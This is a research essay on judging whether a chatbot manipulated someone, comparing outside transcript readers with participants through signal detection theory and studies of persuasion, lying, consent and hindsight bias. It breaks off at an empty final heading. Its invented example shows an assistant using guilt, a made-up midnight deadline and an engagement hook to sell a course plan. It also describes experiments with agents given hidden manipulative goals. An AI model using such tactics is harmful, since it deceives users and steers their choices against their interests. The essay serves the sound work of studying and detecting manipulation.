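# Judging AI manipulation: people reading the transcript compared with people in the conversation

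## Two ways of judging whether an AI manipulated someone

People ask chatbots for advice about money, health, work and relationships, and the chatbots can influence what they think and do. Some of that influence is manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning, often with a hidden aim, instead of giving reasons the person can weigh. Evaluators can ask two groups of people whether an AI manipulated someone. Outside readers took no part in the conversation and rate the finished transcript. Participants talked with the AI and report on the conversation while it runs or just after it ends.

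An invented conversation shows how the position of someone reading a transcript differs from that of the person in the conversation. Ruth is using the assistant on a language-course website and asks whether to switch from the monthly plan to the annual one. The assistant recommends the annual plan. When Ruth writes that she would rather sleep on it, the assistant replies that it has put a lot of care into her study schedule tonight and would hate to see that go to waste. It adds that the annual price ends at midnight, although neither its instructions nor the website mentions a deadline. When Ruth says she is going to bed, the assistant writes, "Before you go, one of your answers tonight really surprised me. Want to know which?"

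An outside reader has the whole transcript and can scroll from the last message back to the guilt line, spend twenty minutes on it, work through a checklist of tactics and ask a colleague. The reader also has no stake in the conversation, because they aren't deciding whether to buy the course. Ruth has to answer each message before she sees the next, so when the midnight deadline appears, she cannot know that another push is coming. But she knows things that aren't in the transcript, such as whether the guilt line stung or made her laugh, that she failed a language exam last spring, and that she had already typed in half her card number.

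A participant's sense of being manipulated can be quite vague. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, interviewed twelve people who had chatted with a deliberately manipulative agent through an interface that labelled its tactics. One of them described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how." An outside reader could not have reported that feeling, but one with a checklist might well have identified the tactic, as the labels did for this participant.

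### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion offers evidence and arguments and leaves the person to judge them. Coercion takes options away, or penalizes refusal so heavily that nobody could reasonably refuse. Manipulation leaves the options open but interferes with how the person chooses among them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes much the same distinctions, but it treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion and so mainly contrasts it with *rational* persuasion.

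Beyond that there is no settled definition, and the choice of definition affects whom an evaluator should ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. An influential version of the bypassing view holds that manipulation is influence the target does not, and could not easily, notice. On this view Ruth is a poor witness almost by definition, since noticing the influence would largely end it. The obvious objection is that people also call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulation, and these are hard to miss. On the pressure view Ruth looks like the best witness, because she is the one under pressure.

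An evaluator probably doesn't need to settle this, as long as they distinguish the tactic from the aim. A tactic is a recognisable manipulative move in the text. Ruth may see that the guilt line is manipulative and still not know that the company told its assistant to sell annual plans.

Her conversation contains three tactics. One is *emotional pressure*, which uses guilt, fear, neediness or insistence to move a person. In the definitions Akbulut and colleagues use, an appeal to guilt makes someone feel that they have acted badly, or would act badly by doing nothing, and an appeal to fear exaggerates a real danger or makes one up. Appealing to emotion is not always manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body are not obviously manipulative, and that making someone feel guilty may be fair if what they plan to do is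 seriously wrong. So a judge has to decide whether the guilt is deserved, and may not be able to tell from the text.

*False urgency* means claiming a deadline or scarcity that does not exist. Akbulut and colleagues define it somewhat more loosely, and their definition could cover a salesman who pressed a customer hard about a real deadline. On the narrower definition, whether the assistant used false urgency depends on whether the course really costs more after midnight. If it does, the assistant helped Ruth by telling her. Neither she nor an outside reader can tell from the wording, so the judges need the price list or the assistant's instructions. Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models lists creating false urgency and exploiting emotions among the ways Claude should not manipulate users against their interests, whatever the business deploying it asks for.

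An *engagement hook* keeps a person in the conversation, for example by withholding something interesting until they reply. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the House version of a law on companion chatbots, requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. These include statements that discourage breaks, and simulated loneliness, guilt or distress when a user signals that they want to leave. The governor signed the act on March 24, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hunton. Simulated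 loneliness is both emotional pressure and an engagement hook, so a coding scheme that allows only one label per message will undercount one of them.

### The wording, the feeling and the change

An evaluation of manipulation may measure what the AI wrote, what the person felt, or what changed in the person. Any of these can easily occur without the others. Ruth might roll her eyes at the guilt line and go to bed, in which case the wording was manipulative but had no other effect. She might buy the annual plan and feel well looked after, in which case her behavior changed but she felt no pressure. Or a remark that looks harmless in the transcript, such as that fluent speakers rarely fail exams, might upset her badly because of what happened last spring.

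Outside readers are well placed to judge wording, and only the participant can report the feeling, but any change in the participant has to be measured separately. Akbulut and colleagues similarly distinguish manipulative process from outcome. The usual measure is belief shift, the difference between a participant's ratings of a statement before and after the conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people rated statements from 0 to 100 before and after a chat of five to ten exchanges. Someone who had come for help with loneliness, for instance, rated the claim that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. Asking Ruth afterwards whether the assistant changed her mind is a much weaker test, because her answer is her own theory of what happened.

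A measured change in someone's choice does not prove that the AI manipulated them, since people also change their minds after talking to a harmless assistant. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave participants hypothetical dilemmas with one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional dilemmas, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to an agent with a hidden manipulative objective, compared with 12.8% after talking to a neutral agent. The gap between the two groups is evidence of manipulation, but it does not show which of the people who switched would have switched anyway.

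### Where the right answer comes from

Suppose the outside readers flag Ruth's conversation and Ruth does not. She may have missed something, or the readers may have mistaken a running joke for a guilt trip. Neither side's judgment should be the default standard for grading the other's, and their disagreement alone cannot show which of them is wrong.

Experimenters get around this by giving the AI a hidden goal, one the participant isn't told about, in some conversations but not others, and assigning participants to the two conditions at random. Sabour and colleagues used a neutral agent that worked for the user's benefit, an agent with a hidden objective, and an agent with a hidden objective plus a list of established psychological tactics. The experimenters know which agent produced each chat, regardless of how anyone later judges it.

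However, the experimenters know only what the AI was instructed to do, and an AI may follow instructions inconsistently. In addition to their human experiments, Akbulut and colleagues generated simulated dialogues and used an LLM judge, a language model that labels text in place of a human reader, to look for manipulative cues. It found them in 64.5% of responses when the model was told to use such cues, 22.3% when it had only the covert goal, and 1.9% when it was simply told to help. A reader who judges a covert-goal conversation to be clean may therefore be right about the wording, even though the judgment is scored as a miss. Researchers can address this by checking the conversations themselves. Shen and colleagues had human annotators confirm, on a sample, that the model pursued its goal. Some of the hidden goals in their study were prosocial, so the AI was covertly steering people towards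 something good for them. Annotators can't settle whether those chats belong with the manipulative or the neutral ones, so the evaluator has to decide in advance.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for flagging

Two rates measure a judge's accuracy when we already know which conversations were manipulative. The hit rate H is the share of manipulative conversations that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of neutral conversations that the judge flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge who flags every conversation has a hit rate of 100%.

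Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for the study of perception, combines the two. It assumes that each conversation leaves the judge with an impression of how manipulative it was. Manipulative chats leave stronger impressions on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the judge flags whatever lands above some personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread:

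d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(65%) is about 0.39 and z(25%) is about −0.67. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell the two kinds of chat apart. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which applies the theory to language models, also gives the standard formula for the threshold, c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]. A positive c means the judge is reluctant to flag.

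Now take invented results for 100 manipulative and 100 neutral conversations.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside readers | 65% | 25% | 1.06 | 0.14 |
| Participants | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |

The readers and the participants discriminate about equally well. The readers' d′ is 1.06 and the participants' is 1.12, a difference well within the sampling error, since each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.2. The groups differ in how readily they say "manipulated". The readers flag 90 conversations and the participants 35, which gives the readers more than twice the hit rate and higher accuracy, at 70% against 62.5%. Under the model, the participants would catch about 67% of the manipulative chats if they relaxed until they too raised false alarms on 25% of the neutral ones. Readers as strict as the participants would catch about 28%.

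Two language models described by Dong and colleagues show this pattern on a test of when to call an external tool. Their accuracy, averaged over the cases where a call was right and the cases where it was wrong, was 65% and 64%, but one hardly ever called the tool and the other called it on most examples. Training can also change sensitivity without much effect on the threshold. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a study of people telling real images from AI-generated ones, training raised d′ by 0.36, while the threshold moved by a statistically insignificant 0.12. An evaluator who gives transcript readers a new checklist and then sees more flags needs to measure sensitivity and threshold separately, because the checklist may have made the readers better at detecting manipulation or only more suspicious.

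A reader can rate fifty transcripts and so have a d′ of their own, but a participant like Ruth gives one verdict on one conversation. The participants' rates therefore have to come from the whole group, and pooling lowers their d′ because people differ in how readily they report manipulation. If individual thresholds vary around their average with standard deviation σ (in the same units as d′), the pooled d′ is the original d′ divided by √(1 + σ²), which for σ = 1 is a loss of nearly 30%. Comparing a pooled group of participants with individually scored readers is therefore biased against the participants.

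When there is no answer key, evaluators often report how much raters agree, using a statistic such as kappa or alpha. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Raters can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all miss the same invented deadline, but agreement near zero means that the label depends largely on who applied it. When Akbulut and colleagues had domain experts label a small set of difficult responses for manipulative cues, alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the LLM judge, and −0.046 between the experts and lay raters.

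## Targets and onlookers in research on salespeople, liars and awkward requests

Some disagreement about whether an AI manipulated someone would remain even if every rater used the same definition, because people in a conversation and people watching it judge it differently. Psychologists and consumer researchers have studied this difference for decades, using encounters with salespeople, liars and experimenters who make awkward requests. These encounters were between humans, often face to face, so the effects may differ in size in a text chat with an AI. The explanations for them are more likely to apply, but some give reason to trust the person in the conversation and others the person watching.

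### Busy customers and idle onlookers

Most adults know roughly how selling works. They know that a shop assistant may earn commission, and that an item described as the last one in stock may not be the last. Consumer researchers call this *persuasion knowledge*, after a model that Friestad and Wright published in 1994. Isaac and Grayson, in *Beyond skepticism*, give the original definition as personal knowledge about persuasion attempts, which people develop and use whenever they believe someone is trying to persuade them. So Ruth may know every sales trick and use none of that knowledge if it doesn't occur to her that a study assistant is selling anything. Researchers who study the goodbye messages of companion apps draw on the same theory.

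In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) write that persuasion knowledge includes both familiarity with common marketing tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. A customer can easily have one without the other.

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, asked when customers use what they know about persuasion. They proposed that it depends on mental load and on the accessibility of an ulterior motive, or how readily it comes to mind. The target of a sales pitch has to listen, reply, compare products and decide, which leaves little attention for wondering why the salesperson is being so nice, while an observer has attention to spare. Several experiments supported their predictions. When the motive was highly accessible, busy targets and unbusy observers both used persuasion knowledge to judge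 the salesperson. When it was less accessible, the targets were less likely to use that knowledge, and they rated the salesperson as more sincere than the observers did.

According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, the researchers varied accessibility through the timing of a compliment. Flattery has an obvious motive before the customer has paid, but the salesperson has less to gain from it after the sale, so the motive is harder to see. Load matters because people first form a quick impression of someone ("what a friendly man") and then correct it for the circumstances ("but he does want the sale"). The correction takes effort, and a busy person may never get to it.

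In *Thinking Backward*, Gilbert and Osborne report a similar result outside shops. People who are busy with a social interaction often fail to use the context to correct their impressions of others. In the first of four experiments, people corrected a mistaken impression once they were no longer busy, but the second showed that this correction was not inevitable. Asking Ruth about the assistant after she has logged off therefore gives her a chance to reconsider, but she may just report the impression she formed while typing.

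A text chat differs from a shop on both factors. Ruth can stop and reread, which is hard to do with a salesman in front of her, so her load is probably lighter. But the assistant's motive is probably less accessible. Shoppers know what a salesperson wants, whereas an assistant on a language-course website looks like part of the course. This puts Ruth close to the condition in which Campbell and Kirmani's targets and observers differed.

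Outside readers usually know that their job is to look for manipulation, so ulterior motives easily come to mind. If they flag more conversations than participants do, the evaluator can't attribute the whole gap to participants being busy, because the readers also knew what to look for.

The kind of hint may matter too. According to Chen Xing's summary, reminding busy targets of persuasion motives in an unrelated context could make them more suspicious, while general knowledge of persuasion tactics did not. If that holds for chatbots, a list of manipulative tactics would help Ruth less than one sentence saying that the company wants its assistant to sell annual plans. Priming unrelated ideas could also keep even observers who were not busy from becoming suspicious, so a reader with plenty of time may still miss a hidden motive.

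Customers don't always err towards trust. For the thesis *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main gave people scenarios in which a salesperson flattered a customer. Those who imagined hearing the flattery before the purchase adjusted accurately for the salesperson's ulterior motive. Those who imagined hearing it after the purchase overcorrected and responded more negatively than the situation warranted. Because the participants were reading a scenario rather than talking to a salesperson, they may have had more attention to spare than a real customer.

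Main, Dahl and Darke also ran experiments with real purchases, at a sunglasses kiosk at UBC, a Canadian university. Clerks complimented customers before the purchase in the first experiment, complimented them after it in the second, and only chatted with them in the third (Florida State University, 2007). All 102 participants were UBC students. The researchers presented their results as evidence of a "sinister attribution error", in which people suspect bad motives more than the facts justify. So targets can raise false alarms as well as miss manipulation, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that a participant's complaint is right just because participants tend to be trusting.

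Onlookers have their own biases. HKUST (2016), a Hong Kong university, described four experiments on how shoppers react when they see a salesperson flatter another customer's dress sense. The researchers measured gut reactions by giving people very little time to answer, and measured more considered reactions separately. According to PsyPost's *The price of envy*, onlookers' gut reactions were as negative when the flattery seemed sincere as when they had good reason to think it insincere. The reason was envy, which was stronger when the flattered customer was a fellow student. Someone paid by the hour to read Ruth's transcript is unlikely to envy her and has time to reconsider. Still, the experiments show that an onlooker's suspicion may have nothing to do with the salesperson's motive.

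A favorable rating also doesn't show that a participant missed the motive. Across four studies, Isaac and Grayson found that using persuasion knowledge can make the persuader more credible. *Sales and sincerity* (2008), a study of customers who earn money by recommending products, found that disclosing the financial motive improved people's opinion of the recommender, but only when they could give the interaction their full attention. If Ruth rates the assistant as sincere, she may have overlooked the sales motive, or noticed it and decided that the advice was good anyway. Researchers could find out which only by asking her directly what she thought the assistant was trying to do.

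### Talking with a liar and watching one

Some manipulation is plain lying, such as the midnight deadline if the price stays the same afterwards. Researchers have far more data on lies than on flattery. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without training or special aids. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, correctly identifying 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Their average d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two apart, was 0.24, where 0 is guessing.

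Eleven of the studies compared judges who were talking with the speaker to judges who watched the speaker talk with someone else. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they told lies from truths (their sensitivity, in signal detection terms). Accuracy was 0.29 standard deviations above chance for conversation partners and 0.21 for onlookers. But partners had a higher threshold for calling something a lie. In the five studies with usable figures on this, they judged speakers more truthful than onlookers did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

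Bond and DePaulo also compared averages across the whole literature, where the onlookers were slightly more accurate as well. The first two columns below are their unadjusted figures. The last two are calculated from them, assuming that half the statements were lies and that the same judges produced both averages, which is only roughly true.

| Judge | Statements judged truthful | Judgments correct | Lies flagged | Truths flagged |
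|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with the speaker | 65.3% | 52.3% | 37% | 32% |
| Watching the speaker talk with someone else | 55.5% | 54.1% | 49% | 40% |

These rates imply a d′ of about 0.12 for partners and 0.21 for onlookers, both very low. The thresholds differ more, with c at about 0.39 for partners and 0.14 for onlookers. The studies behind the two rows also differ in other ways, such as whether the liars had time to prepare. When Bond and DePaulo adjusted for several such differences, the gap in accuracy shrank to 1.2 percentage points and the gap in belief to 5.3. The controlled comparisons are better evidence on accuracy, and they give no reason to prefer onlookers.

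Bond and DePaulo think partners believe more because people are reluctant to call a statement a lie when that implies the person in front of them is a liar. This reluctance might be weaker with a chatbot, since Ruth risks no embarrassment if she ticks "the assistant lied to me" on a private form. Someone who has spent months confiding in a companion app may still be reluctant.

In ten experimental comparisons, people distinguished lies from truths better with written transcripts than with silent video, and transcripts did not differ significantly from recordings with sound, so a reader who can't see or hear the speaker loses little accuracy. In five comparisons, though, readers were more suspicious than viewers of audiovisual recordings, judging statements less truthful by about a third of a standard deviation. In a chat with an AI, the participant also reads text, so the medium can't explain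 why an outside reader would be more suspicious than Ruth.

Hiring experts may not help much either. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which professionals, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, and nonprofessionals assessed the same statements. The professionals were no better at telling lies from truths. But these were snap judgments of strangers, and someone who has studied chatbot transcripts for months might still do better.

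The typical statement in this literature lasted 52 seconds, and the judges had to decide on the spot. Bond and DePaulo regard this as a serious limitation, because outside the laboratory people seldom discover a lie from how the liar behaved at the time. They usually find out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or other people. An outside reader with twenty minutes and the website's price list is much better placed than those judges, and so is Ruth if she checks the price the next morning. Lying is also only part of manipulation, and the assistant's guilt line could work on Ruth without containing any checkable falsehood.

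### How free people feel to refuse

In the research on flattery and lies, onlookers mostly thought worse of the speaker than targets did, but onlookers see less pressure than targets do. Sommers and Bohns (2019) studied this in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* because American courts have to decide whether people who let the police search them did so voluntarily. Like an outside reader, a judge has to decide how free someone felt in an encounter the judge only heard about.

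In their first experiment, an experimenter asked 103 people to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the experimenter could take them out of the room and "check for some things". All but three (97%) complied. Another 100 people in the same laboratory only imagined the request. About 28% predicted that they would hand over their phones, and 14% thought a reasonable person would.

The groups also rated how free they felt, or would feel, to refuse. The researchers averaged five ratings, such as how awkward and how easy it was to say no, on a scale from 1 to 7. People who had faced the request averaged 3.3, and people who imagined it averaged 4.1. The difference of 0.7 standard deviations is sizable, but much smaller than the gap in behavior. Someone who saw only the ratings would think refusing felt moderately difficult and would be unlikely to guess that almost nobody refused.

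In a second experiment, the experimenter told people that they could say no. This did not significantly reduce compliance or make people feel freer. The authors think this is because people comply for social reasons, which remain after they learn their rights.

The finding has held up well. Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, found that 27% of people predicted they would allow such a search, while 92% of those who faced the request agreed. The gap also appeared when the request was to search purses and backpacks, and it persisted in a more representative sample where people earned money for accurate predictions. The earlier paper by Sommers and Bohns also looked at real traffic stops. Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search in one six-month period, and 16,225 agreed. Online participants guessed, on average, that about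 65% had agreed.

This suggests that an outside reader may immediately recognize the assistant's guilt line as emotional pressure but still rate it as mild because it looks so easy to ignore. Ruth may find it hard to ignore and have no label for it. Readers could then be more likely than participants to say that the assistant used a tactic, but less likely to say that it was hard to refuse. A single question about "how manipulative" the chat was would mix these two judgments.

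It is uncertain how much of this applies to chatbots. The experimenter was in the room and had a university's authority behind the request, whereas Ruth can close the tab. The people who imagined the request were also predicting behavior, while a transcript reader can see whether the participant gave in. That should narrow the gap, although a reader who sees Ruth buy the plan may conclude that she wanted it. People who had just handed over their phones might also have described themselves as less free partly to make sense of what they had done, so their ratings aren't a perfect measure of pressure either.

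### Reading with the ending in hand

Transcript readers often know how a conversation ended before they judge how it began, which can lead to *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. *I Knew It All Along* (Winters and Jeglic, 2016) tested for this bias in judgments of sexual grooming, in which an abuser gains the trust of a child and the surrounding adults before abusing the child. Like much manipulation, grooming consists largely of acts that look harmless individually.

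Winters and Jeglic gave 526 undergraduates a page and a half about John, a teacher who coaches a boy named Robbie at baseball. In one version, John showed common grooming behaviors, such as always offering Robbie a ride home and having him sit on his lap. A second version added a closing paragraph saying that John had been convicted of molesting 20 children, including Robbie. A third replaced the grooming behaviors with innocent ones, such as high-fiving the players and sitting next to Robbie. Students rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that John was a child molester. Those who had read about the conviction had to say what they would have estimated without it.

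| Version | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Innocent behavior, no outcome given | 17 |
| Grooming behavior, no outcome given | 31 |
| Grooming behavior, conviction given | 61 |

The grooming raised the rating by 14 points, and the paragraph about the conviction raised it by another 30, even though the students were trying to ignore it. Knowing the outcome also led more students to notice inappropriate behavior. When John was not a relative, 81% of students who knew the outcome listed at least one such behavior, compared with 59% of those who didn't. When he was Robbie's uncle, the figures were 69% and 45%. In the non-relative version, knowing the outcome raised the share who mentioned the lap-sitting from 38% to 50%.

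We can't tell whether students flagged more because the outcome helped them recognise grooming or because it made them suspicious of anything John did, even a high-five. John was guilty in the story, and the experiment had no version in which he behaved innocently and students learned of a conviction. Evaluators of AI transcripts face the same problem if they tell readers which conversations came from an agent with a hidden goal. The readers will probably report more tactics in those conversations, including some that may not be there.

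The main result also held in *Retrospective Perceptions of Grooming in Same-Sex versus Opposite-Sex Child Sexual Abuse* (2022), where readers who learned that abuse had occurred gave higher ratings than readers who were not told. People's foresight may be even weaker than the 14-point difference suggests. Winters and Jeglic (2016), in *Stages of Sexual Grooming*, showed people stories about different stages of grooming and found no differences between the ratings. They concluded that people may be unable to spot potentially predatory behavior beforehand.

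A conviction for molesting 20 children is a far stronger cue than learning that Ruth bought the annual plan, so hindsight bias in a chatbot evaluation is likely to be smaller than 30 points. It could also affect participants, because Ruth is answering in hindsight too if the experimenter reveals the hidden goal before asking whether she had noticed anything. She avoids this only by reporting before she learns the goal. Even then, her reports will reflect what she knows about later messages unless she makes them during the conversation.

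### Marking each message during the game

Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private, form alliances and often betray them, provides an example of such live reports. Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected twelve games in which the players labelled messages as they went. Senders marked whether a message contained a lie, and recipients marked whether they believed it. The game has no outside readers, so these labels alone can't show how participants and onlookers differ. But they include the sender's own record of whether each message was meant to deceive, which most evaluations lack.

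The messages researchers most want to study can be rare, even in a game famous for treachery. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) reused the twelve games to study deception in negotiations, but deceptive moves, the category closest to its subject, made up less than 1.7% of all messages. Lies of all kinds together were more common, at 80 in a test sample of 1,000.

When manipulation is rare, most flags can be false alarms. Suppose that 1.7% of an assistant's messages are manipulative, and that outside readers flag 65% of those and 25% of the harmless ones, as in the previous section's invented example. Only about 4% of their flags would be correct. For participants who flag 30% and 5%, about 9% of flags would be correct, but they would miss more than two thirds of the manipulative messages. Participants' reluctance to flag looks like a weakness when half the conversations are manipulative, as in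 many experiments, but less so in ordinary use.

True-or-false labels also miss a lot. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of Cicero, an AI that plays Diplomacy, builds on the same lie annotations and notes that some top players deceive intentionally without saying anything untrue. A broken promise might be a betrayal or a mistyped order, and "I typed it wrong" might itself be a lie. Measuring deception properly would require estimating what the other player believed before and after the message, which the researchers left to future work. Ruth's assistant could keep her up late with a truthful remark about a surprising answer, and a true-or-false label would not flag it.

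Diplomacy players negotiate in writing, so their situation resembles a chat with an AI more closely than a sunglasses kiosk does. But they know that the others may betray them, and they have to answer questions about honesty at every turn as part of the labelling. Ruth, by contrast, came for help with a language course. If an evaluator asked her after each message whether she believed it, she would probably become more suspicious, and she would also have one more thing to attend to.

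## How far transcript readers agree with the user and with each other

The Diplomacy players labelled messages as they played, but nobody outside the game labelled the same messages. A direct comparison needs *paired readers*, outsiders who each read one participant's transcript and answer the same questions as that participant. Researchers have collected such pairs for chatbot conversations, but they asked about empathy, enjoyment and quality rather than manipulation. Their results are still relevant to manipulation, because a reader who can't tell whether a user found the chatbot friendly probably can't tell whether the user was hurt by a message meant to cause guilt.

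### The same chats rated from both sides

*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) offers the most direct comparison. It used 1,920 dialogues between people and four older chatbots. Each person acted out an assigned emotion and situation over six turns, with equal numbers of positive and negative situations. Afterwards, the person rated how polite, empathetic, likable, repetitive and sensible the chatbot was, and scored the whole dialogue from 1 to 3. In October 2023, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read the same dialogues and rate them in the same way. Three readers rated each dialogue.

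The readers barely agreed with each other. Alpha, the agreement statistic, ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall score. Carelessness can't fully explain this, since the researchers admitted only workers with strong track records and threw out a quarter of the assignments for suspicious timing or contradictory answers. They also calculated alpha for another set of chatbot dialogues that outside readers had rated, and got values around 0.

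The readers didn't agree much with the users either. Across dialogues, the correlation between the readers' scores and the user's was 0.32, which accounts for about 10% of the variation in the users' scores. GPT-4, which received detailed instructions and the same dialogues, reached a correlation of 0.58 with the users' scores.

Readers also missed effects that were clear in the users' ratings. Users' ratings differed between the four chatbots and between positive and negative situations, and the gap between situations was larger for some chatbots than for others. Readers' scores showed only the difference between chatbots. An evaluator who had asked only readers would have found no evidence that the emotional setting mattered, which would be a problem in a study of emotional pressure.

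When Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the scores for each system, the Pearson correlation between readers and users rose to 0.97, but the Spearman rank correlation, which depends only on whether both groups put the systems in the same order, was 0.61 and not statistically significant. The p-values imply that there were only eight averages, presumably one per chatbot for positive situations and one for negative. With so few points, one or two chatbots that are much better or worse than the rest can push the Pearson correlation close to 1 even if readers and users order the others differently. The 0.97 is therefore weak evidence that readers can stand in for users when comparing systems. Readers like these would probably notice that one assistant is far more manipulative than another, but I wouldn't rely on them to rank two similar ones.

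The users in this study were acting. Someone pretending to have lost a job has fewer private feelings to report than Ruth, who actually failed an exam, so readers may agree less with real users. The chatbots date from around 2020 and 2021, and some of the agreement may come from nonsensical replies that anyone would rate poorly.

### How much of the gap is noise

A correlation of 0.32 is weaker evidence that readers don't see what users experience than it looks, because individual ratings are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation even when readers are right on average. Two standard formulas from psychological test theory give the size of this effect.

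The first gives the reliability of an average. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between dialogues, as readers of this kind see them, and not the quirks of whoever happened to rate them. If one reader's score has reliability r, the average of k readers has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the alpha of 0.11 is treated as the reliability of a single reader, the average of three readers' ratings has a reliability of 0.33 / 1.22, or about 0.27. Nearly three quarters of the variation in that average is therefore noise.

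By the second formula, the correlation between two noisy scores can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the user's score were perfectly reliable, the maximum would be √0.27, or about 0.52. The observed 0.32 is 62% of that maximum, and 0.62 is also the correlation we should expect between users' scores and the average score of an unlimited number of such readers. The table shows the expected correlations for smaller panels.

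| Readers per dialogue | Pooled reliability | Expected correlation with the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 30 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.62 |

These figures are rough. They assume that readers err independently, and they are sensitive to alpha. If alpha were 0.15, the last entry would fall to 0.54. Users' scores are also noisy. If their reliability were 0.7, a plausible value, the cap for three readers would drop to about 0.43, and the readers' underlying agreement with users would rise to about 0.74. So noise explains a lot of the gap but probably not all of it.

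GPT-4's correlation of 0.58 is above the 0.52 cap, so three readers this noisy couldn't have matched it however well they understood the users, though an unlimited panel of them might have. GPT-4 may have correlated more strongly because it was more consistent, not because it understood the users' feelings better.

Noise also explains how 0.32 and 0.97 can both be correct. If there were eight averages, each covered 240 dialogues and 720 reader ratings, so most of the noise cancelled out. Averaging across dialogues does not help an evaluator judge whether a single conversation, such as Ruth's, was manipulative.

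### Readers who agree with each other and still miss the user

Evaluators can deal with noise by hiring more readers, but Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023), in *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators*, found a gap between participants' and outsiders' ratings that more readers wouldn't close. They recorded people chatting in Japanese for 15 to 20 minutes with an on-screen character that a hidden human operator controlled. Afterwards, 155 participants answered 18 questions about rapport, such as whether the dialogue had been boring or well coordinated. Five outsiders watched each video and answered the same questions about the participant. Unlike transcript readers, they could see the participant's face and hear the voice.

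These outsiders were consistent with each other, with a pooled reliability of 0.81 to 0.88 for their average rapport score. Scores that reliable could correlate at 0.9 or more with the participants' own answers if those answers were perfectly reliable. The actual correlation was 0.34, or about 0.37 after correcting for noise in the outsiders' scores. Noise in the participants' answers may explain some of the remaining gap, but the outsiders clearly shared a view of these conversations that the participants mostly didn't hold.

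The outsiders did best on questions about content, with correlations of 0.38 for "unsatisfying" and 0.35 for "engrossing". They did worst on atmosphere, where the correlations for "friendly", "positive" and "cooperative" were 0.13 or lower and not statistically significant. This suggests that readers may struggle to judge emotional pressure, which often depends on how warm the relationship feels to the person in it.

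Outsiders also seemed to base all their answers on one general impression. A single dimension, roughly good to bad, accounted for 79% of the variation in their answers to the 18 questions, compared with 48% for participants. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Komatani and colleagues averaged the answers of five outsiders, which removes individual quirks, but had only one set of answers from each participant. Still, evaluators who ask readers many questions about a transcript may learn little more than whether the readers liked the assistant.

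Sixty participants also watched their own videos straight after the conversation and rated how much they had enjoyed each exchange. Their ratings correlated with the outsiders' ratings at 0.43 on average, but the correlation ranged from 0.01 for one participant, which is almost no relationship, to 0.79 for another. The outsiders agreed with each other more when the participant had an agreeable personality.

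Readers may share a bias against chatbots that act like companions. Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), in *COMPANIONSIM*, asked 628 American adults, and then 3,646 people in four countries, to rate simulated chats. In some, the chatbot validated the user's feelings, described emotions of its own or called the user "my darling". In both experiments, these behaviors slightly reduced how much readers liked the chatbot and how far they would rely on it. Ratings fell consistently when the chatbot claimed a relationship with the user.

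Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy humanlike behavior in a one-on-one chat even if the same behavior seems insincere or threatening to an onlooker. Their chats had no real users, so they couldn't test this. If they are right, adding thousands of readers would only give a more precise estimate of what readers think. Who the readers are would matter more than how many there are, since women, older people and infrequent AI users tended to react more negatively to the companion behaviors.

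### Whether the participant can be wrong

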